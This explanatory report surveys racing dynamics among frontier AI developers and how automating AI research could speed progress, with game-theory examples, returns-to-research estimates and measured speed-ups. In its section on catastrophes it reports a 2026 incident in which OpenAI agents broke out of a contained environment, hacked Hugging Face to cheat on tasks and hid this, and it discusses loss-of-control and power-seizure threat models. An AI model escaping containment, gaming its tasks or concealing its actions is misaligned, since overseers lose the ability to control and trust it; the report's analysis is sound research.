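# Racing Dynamics and the Number of Developers in Automated AI Research

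## The race to automate AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The systems propose ideas, write code, run experiments and judge the results, work that only people did until recently. AI already does a growing share of this work at the leading AI companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and they are competing to automate the rest. Economists, forecasters and the companies disagree about how much faster AI will improve as a result, how the competition affects safety, and whether the world would be safer with one leading developer or several.

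*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of AI research roughly by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The report counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation, from coding assistants to full automation, in which AI systems drive the whole process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses a separate term, recursive self-improvement, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic said it had not reached this point by June 2026. Its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified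 experiment, but did much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

AI companies are automating AI research on purpose. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), every frontier lab's public roadmap includes the milestone of AI agents that build their own next versions.

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) names four American companies at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Meta and the chip maker Nvidia joined them in signing a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. China is the other leading country, and DeepSeek is among its best-known developers.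 Chinese models trail the American ones by months, and their developers' main handicap is a shortage of compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train models, run them and do research. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one and attributes it to Nvidia's chips and the export controls that limit Chinese access to them. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

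### Speed, safety and the number of developers

Once AI systems can do research, they can help build better systems, which can then do more research or do it better. If this feedback loop is strong enough to compress years of progress into months, it is called an "intelligence explosion". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome the usual obstacles, such as diminishing returns to research labour. Experts at the Georgetown workshop were divided, with some expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and others expecting slower progress that levels off early.

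The faster the loop runs, the more it is worth to be first. In most industries, a firm three months behind its rival loses some sales. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), writing about states, pointed out that in an intelligence explosion a rival a few months behind could be many technological generations behind in capability, perhaps far enough for the leader to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons. This gives everyone more reason to hurry just when people have the least time to check the AI systems' work.

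Racing can reduce safety investment, meaning the compute, staff time and delay that a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause serious harm. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of the race, Gan (2026) has labs divide their chips between serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research. A chip used for one of these is not available for the others. Delay counts as safety investment because a lab that advances more slowly gives safety research more time before each new level of capability arrives. Rivals can exploit delay more directly than other kinds of safety investment. Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab alone would mostly change who the front-runner is. A company that would rather not stop has an interest in that conclusion, but Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the model to reach a similar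 one, that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs.

Competition may increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms downstream of a shared AI provider and finds that they generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise industry profit, although competition also reduces the profits that fund this investment. It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier labs, because trying to reach a milestone first is different from competing in a product market.

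Whether one developer is safer than several depends on how rivalry affects safety investment and how much automation speeds up research. If rivalry drives safety investment down, merging the labs should make a catastrophe less likely. But a single developer with a long lead has nobody to check it, and a merger within one country does not remove foreign competition. If automation barely accelerates research, a lead of a few months stays small and gives the leader little extra power.

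### Races, equilibrium, externality and hazard

In a race, each developer gains from arriving before the others, so it has a reason to go faster than it otherwise would. Theorists predict the outcome by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs compete for a market worth 100, and that each can work carefully or fast. At equal pace each has an even chance of winning. A fast lab beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. But each lab that goes fast adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both labs with nothing. On average a lab can then expect:

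| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 | 18 |
| Lab is fast | 72 | 40 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by both going slow. Neither can fix this alone, because a lab that slows down by itself drops to 18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Connor Martin, the former US Treasury official in the CFR interview, thinks the labs see their position that way.

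The trap depends on the numbers, however. If a fast lab beat a careful one only 55 percent of the time, going fast would bring 49.5 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 40.5 against a fast one. Both labs would then stay careful out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find both kinds of outcome in a much richer model of two firms, which race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high enough.

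An externality is a cost of an action that falls on someone other than the person who decides on it, such as the smoke from a factory. In the example above, a lab that goes fast against a fast rival raises the probability of losing the whole market by 10 percentage points, which is an average loss of 10 for the two labs combined. The lab counts only the 5 that it loses itself and ignores the 5 that its rival loses. Gan calls this the hazard externality. In the model's baseline it gets worse as labs join, because each of N identical labs counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. People outside the industry bear the danger too. Shulman and Armstrong's main complaint about an AI arms race was that an accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to a few.

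A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is 99 percent, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 89 percent. That leaves about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over the year. (Adding up twelve lots of 1 percent gives 12, which is slightly too high, because the later months only matter if the earlier ones went well.)

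Monthly hazards make it possible to compare a short, dangerous period with a longer, less dangerous one. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the monthly hazard falls by a larger factor than the time grows. A hazard of 2 percent a month for six months gives a total risk of about 11 percent. A lab that takes twice as long and halves the monthly hazard faces about the same total risk. If it takes four times as long and still only halves the hazard, so that it spends 24 months at 1 percent, the total rises to about 21 percent.

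The effect of a pause depends on where the danger comes from. Part of it, which Gan calls state hazard, comes from models already running and accumulates for as long as they stay in use. The rest, step hazard, comes from building a more capable model that may behave in ways its developers have never seen, so it grows with each advance in capability rather than with time. A pause stops the step hazard at once, but the state hazard continues and shrinks only as safety research catches up with existing models.

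### What counts as a catastrophe

In most of this work, the catastrophe is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Gan interprets the danger this way and assumes it rises with capability, because a more capable model is both more likely to have unintended goals and better able to escape. Toner and colleagues quote a warning from leaders in the field about "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Some models are vaguer about the catastrophe, such as the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which assumes only that some AI disaster is possible and becomes more likely the more a developer skimps on precautions.

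Misuse, in which an AI system carries out a user's harmful request, is a separate danger from losing control of the system. The CFR interview gives a recent example of each. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they concealed what they were doing. Martin describes this as OpenAI losing control of its technology. The example of misuse comes from Anthropic, which reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help in building bioweapons.

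A seizure of power could happen even if the AI works exactly as its owner intends. GovAI warns that a decisive lead could severely erode checks and balances between states, within states and inside companies. Shulman and Armstrong raised the possibility that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could end in permanent totalitarianism.

The number of developers may affect the three dangers differently. Merging every lab into one would end the race between them and might well lower the chance of losing control, but it would also put all of the most capable systems under one organization. Gan's catastrophe probabilities exclude misuse and seizure of power, so a lower probability does not necessarily mean a safer world.

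### Where the ideas come from

The argument about the feedback loop is older than the AI industry. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that the machine could design still better ones, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a proviso that Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes in full. Economists began modeling races separately, in work on patents. In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms spend money on research, and the first to make the discovery wins a prize. Each firm's spending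 sets its hazard rate for making the discovery. Adding firms brings the discovery forward even though each firm spends less, but the firms waste effort by duplicating one another's work. In the 1980s other economists let the firms watch each other's progress, overtake, or become discouraged after falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in none of these early models does research create a disaster that all the firms share. Shulman and Armstrong applied that idea to AI in 2011, in a paper that compared an AI arms race with the nuclear one and included a simple game-theoretic model of it. Two years later Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a formal model of an AI race in which a team can get ahead by cutting its precautions.

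### What "number of developers" can mean

The competitors in the 2013 model are "teams", and the model works the same way whether they are companies or countries. In practice the distinction matters a lot, because merging the American labs would reduce the number of competing American companies from several to one but leave the number of competing national blocs at two. In Shulman and Armstrong, the racers are governments. Fudenberg and Koh have two profit-maximising firms in mind, and say only that they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

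A third way is to count frontiers, meaning separate lines of development that each advance on their own findings. There can be fewer frontiers than companies. Gan considers an idealised form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then build on one shared frontier and none can get ahead, however many there are. Actual releases come late and omit some findings, so real open source falls between one shared frontier and a separate frontier for each lab.

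When labs have separate frontiers, a newcomer's effect also depends on where its compute comes from. Suppose three labs have 4 units each, for a total of 12. If a fourth lab brings 4 more, the total rises to 16 and the other three can keep their pace. If it has to draw on the same 12, each lab has only 3, and the original three can keep their pace only by taking chips away from customers or safety. In Gan's model, every new lab has its own compute. Gan contrasts this with the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who assume a fixed pool and find that splitting it among more developers shifts resources toward speed. Which model is closer to reality depends on how quickly chip supply can grow to meet a newcomer's orders.

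Danger, like compute, needs careful treatment because each new frontier may add its own hazard, or the industry's total hazard at a given pace may stay the same however many labs share it. Gan tries both assumptions. If the total at a given pace stays the same, each additional lab makes all of them race harder. If each frontier adds its own hazard, individual labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

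## How automating AI research could speed up progress

Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, according to GovAI, and labs compete hard to hire them. An AI system that can do the same work is software, so a lab can copy it and run the copies in parallel. GovAI thinks this could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

AI researchers, working alongside people or replacing them, find better ways to train and run models. Their discoveries raise software efficiency, the capability a lab gets from each unit of compute. If software efficiency doubles, chips that could run 100,000 AI researchers can run 200,000 equally good ones, or fewer but better ones. The larger or better workforce then makes further discoveries, so the feedback loop can continue without the lab buying more chips.

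Software efficiency was rising fast even when people did nearly all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

The loop can start before automation is complete. An AI system that only writes code still saves researchers time, which they can spend on choosing and interpreting experiments. But with partial automation the loop still includes people, and their number does not grow when software improves.

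### Chips, factories and money

AI can improve hardware too. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes separate feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. A lab can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it, so one round of the software loop can take weeks or months. A new chip design usually needs a year or more to reach mass production. Producing many more chips means building factories, which takes several years.

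Davidson and colleagues expect the hardware loops to start more gradually, but think they could eventually become very fast, even if a software explosion never happens or soon levels off. They also think an explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also needed chips and factories would spread it over many countries and industries.

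In another slow loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and research. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening inside AI companies. In their model, the strengths of the loops add up, so several loops together can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, similarly finds that automation can offset diminishing returns in two ways: advances in one research field help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Arguments about an explosion within months mostly concern software alone, because the other loops have less time to take effect.

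### When the loop accelerates

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats AI improving AI as one of many positive feedback loops and examines when such loops make growth accelerate. AI progress would accelerate if the research workforce grew faster than the work got harder.

Write A for software efficiency and E for all the research effort that has gone into it so far. In the simplest model,

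A = E^r

where r is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when E doubles. At r = 2, doubling total effort quadruples efficiency. At r = 0.7, it raises efficiency by only about 62 percent.

To double A, a lab has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, the workforce grows in proportion to A, so the lab also works twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

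2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer. At exactly 1 they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Here are the results if the first doubling takes 6 months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
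|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 321 months |

At r = 2, the doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months, 2.1 months and so on. However many there are, their total time never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient in less than two years.

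That cannot happen, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. Parts of the software may already be close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50 percent efficiency and so can improve by at most a factor of two. As the remaining gains shrink, r falls, and once it drops below 1, each doubling starts to take longer than the last. It is not clear how far away that point is. Davidson and colleagues think each of their three loops could raise effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, but nobody can check that estimate against experience.

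Whether r is above or below 1 matters less over a few doublings than in the long run. If the first doubling takes 6 months, five doublings take about 27 months at r = 1.1 and 35 months at r = 0.9. A burst of progress can also occur with r below 1 if automation suddenly adds a lot of research labour. The first doublings then come quickly, and later ones take longer.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both grew steadily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), a GovAI paper, estimates that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This figure combines three estimates based on training with one based on the fall in compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test. Research effort, measured by staff at the frontier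 labs, grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 from progress in computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues used chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used both computer vision and language models. The last column shows the result of the formula above for each central estimate.

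| Source | Field | r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

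Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include 1. An earlier Forethought estimate was a range of 1 to 4, with no central value.

Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, counting both people and experiments, triples every year. If efficiency also triples, r is 1. But they list one estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across the whole process of building a model, and another of a 2.5-fold gain for the initial stage of training at frontier scale. With the same growth in effort, these give r of about 2.1 and 0.8. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for knowing all the other inputs together.

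A more basic problem is that all these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research and the labs' compute was growing. Using them to predict what happens when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips assumes that extra AI labour will be as useful as extra human labour was.

### How large the speed-up could be

The size of an explosion depends on r, how much automation speeds up research at the start, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. At r = 2, five doublings take 17 months if the first takes 6 months, but less than 6 months if the first takes 2 months.

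Davidson and Houlden ran simulations that varied all three. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten years into one. To estimate the limits, they asked people how software might become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much. In a later discussion, one of the authors accepted that the uncertainty about these limits was far wider than the simulations allowed, which leaves more room for a very dramatic explosion.

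The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. With median settings, and if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last. In the simple formula, that would correspond to an r of about 0.8. But the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

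In the full model, growing compute and better coding make progress faster than this. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a 26 percent chance from the model that less than a year would pass between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. He raised this to 30 percent, and the chance of less than three years from 43 to 60 percent. He did so partly because the model left out automated hardware research and production, which have longer lead times but might make a substantial difference within a year.

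Automating AI research could produce large gains even without an explosion driven by software alone. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate. It projects that by 2035, even without full automation, research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high and software 1,000 to 100 million times as efficient. Stronger diminishing returns and slower automation push back its forecast date the most.

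Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the loop can sustain itself yet. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r at 1, they calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes a lab's research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, over a period in which its models gained about 16 points. That works out to 9 percent a point, a little over half of what the loop needed. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But they also think each new point raises productivity more than earlier ones did, so an average over the whole period may understate the loop's current strength.

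Forecasts became much more aggressive in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace all of a lab's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, because a measured speed-up shows how fast research is going now, not whether the next doubling will take more or less time than the last.

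### Whether experiments need more chips

If there are many AI researchers but few chips, the researchers may spend their time waiting to run experiments. A new training method may seem promising in theory and fail in practice, so researchers have to test it, which uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

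In economics, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a lab then gets 1,000 times as much labour with the same compute. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort roughly doubles, and adding more labour can't raise it beyond double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the conditions for an explosion depend heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible whenever the returns to research are high enough, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, so much easier that a fixed human staff could have set one off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

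They tried to estimate σ from what labs bought. Their data cover 27 company-years of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. If compute is treated as an ordinary input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which suggests that compute can easily be substituted for labour.

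But frontier models also grew much larger, so each experiment near the frontier needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of these experiments a lab could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

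The paper does not settle which of the two results is right. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Both results also assume that research compute was always one third of training compute at every company. A constant error in that ratio would not matter. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds constant the number of these experiments a company could run.

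More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but if a lab also uses it to build a more capable frontier model, the experiments have to match that model, and the lab can run only as many as before. Better research methods could help more. AI researchers might design experiments more carefully, or predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones. If a test at one thousandth of the size is just as informative, the lab can run a thousand of them on the same chips. Lifland adds that a lab with vast amounts of AI labour could move towards research that needs fewer experiments. No one knows how much these changes could help, because no lab has ever had so much more labour than compute.

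Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on σ inconclusive. They suggest that labs could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Compute could also limit what labs get out of their discoveries. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a lab whose compute stopped growing might find better algorithms that it could not fully use. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which algorithmic improvements stop helping once they outrun the available training compute. Past progress did favour large models, but this may be because labs kept expanding their compute and looked for methods that suited it. A lab with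 a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work at its current scale.

### Whether ideas run out

Easy discoveries come first. Labs have already removed duplicate text from their training data and worked out how to balance a model's size against the amount of data, so they cannot make those gains again. In long-established industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

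The simple model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lower r means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, or that researchers working in parallel duplicate more of one another's work. An estimate of r above 1 therefore means that growth in the workforce has more than made up for both effects, at least in the past. Accepting such an estimate and then subtracting something for ideas getting harder would count that effect twice.

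Ignoring diminishing returns is also a serious mistake, which the AI Futures Project made in its earlier model, published with the *AI 2027* scenario. The model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by about two years. Accounting for experiment compute delayed it by about one more year.

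The remaining worry is that r will fall. AI systems may be especially good at finding one kind of improvement and exhaust it quickly. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute a model uses, and AI eliminates almost all of the compute one of them needs. The total falls by only about half, and further gains have to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, especially where results are easy to check, as with code that makes a model run faster. Architectures are harder to improve because testing a new one takes expensive experiments.

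### Tasks that AI cannot do

The simple model treats a large number of mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of an AI system does not help with a task that the system cannot do at all.

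Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

The tasks left to humans limit research output, but that limit can still be quite high. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks with unlimited labour, and all the researchers move to the remaining 10 percent. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, output rises at most tenfold. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far tasks can make up for one another, the limit is about 370 times the original output. In both cases, the limit keeps rising only if AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

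To estimate how fast this happens, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of the software and research tasks in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of this trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli puts the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

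In the simulations, efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle. Both improve fast enough in 49 percent of the simulations, only capability does in another 37 percent, and only efficiency does in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations cover the spread of published evidence and that evidence is poor. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely. Longer time horizons may also do little to help automate the last remaining tasks if those tasks are hard because they require good judgement rather than a long time.

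### Training takes time

Training a new frontier model from scratch takes months, and a lab cannot use the model as a researcher until training finishes. In the worked example with r = 2, the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months and the tenth takes about 8 days. If every doubling took at least 3 months because it needed a new training run, ten doublings would take about 34 months instead of 20, and after the first few, progress would be exponential instead of accelerating.

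A lab can also get more useful research from an existing model by making it cheaper to run, training it further on particular skills, or giving it better tools. When the lab does train a new model, it can use better software to shorten the training run, giving up some capability in each generation to get the next one sooner. If efficiency has doubled, for example, the lab can train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips.

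## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Figures on how much AI helps AI research measure three different things: the share of the work that AI does, how much each researcher gets done, and how fast the models improve. These figures can differ widely even within one lab. Suppose a lab's researchers spend a quarter of their time writing code, and AI takes over all of it. AI then writes 100 percent of the code, but each researcher gets only a third more done. If half of the lab's progress comes from research and half from growing compute, its models improve at most 17 percent faster.

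### The share of the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The company reported in an October securities filing that the share was over 90 percent in September.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimated the share of all its research and development that Claude was leading. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported 26 percent for August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Claude models did the rating. Models can rate far more work than people have time to read, but they would inflate the result if they counted carrying out a plan as choosing one.

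AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in October, about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. The remaining 12 percent can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, because Google counted code changes and Anthropic counted research that Claude led under supervision.

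### Output per researcher

Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Their research output cannot have grown nearly as much. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and most of these are worth less than the ones they used to write. In July, when the reported increase was eightfold, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, individual researchers would be a little over twice as productive.

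People also have to check the code that AI writes. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it themselves. If checking a change takes a third as long as writing it once did, coding can be at most three times as fast, however quickly the AI writes.

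Asking researchers how much more they get done avoids counting code, but people are bad at judging their own productivity. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from a survey about the Mythos Preview model. In the same survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. One changed answer would move that result by almost six percentage points. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

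### How fast the models improve

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

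According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

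METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. At that share, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 on the 1.9 estimate, and about 0.3 of the extra 0.4 on the 1.4 estimate.

Progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes nearly all of that faster period.

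If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains this with an example in which software and training compute each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving software takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the lab has no extra compute for experiments, tripling the rate of software improvement takes nine times the labour.

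Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the final guess is about 10. That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff now report informally, though such reports are unreliable. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. If σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could triple output. In that case, either software progress did not have to speed up that much or something besides labour helped.

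In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The interview included no measured trend to support this. He may have been using the term loosely, or thinking of newer work.

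### OpenAI's pretraining record

A different kind of evidence comes from OpenAI, which published its internal pretraining loss figures in November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

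That ratio is high partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal in that time, mostly through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

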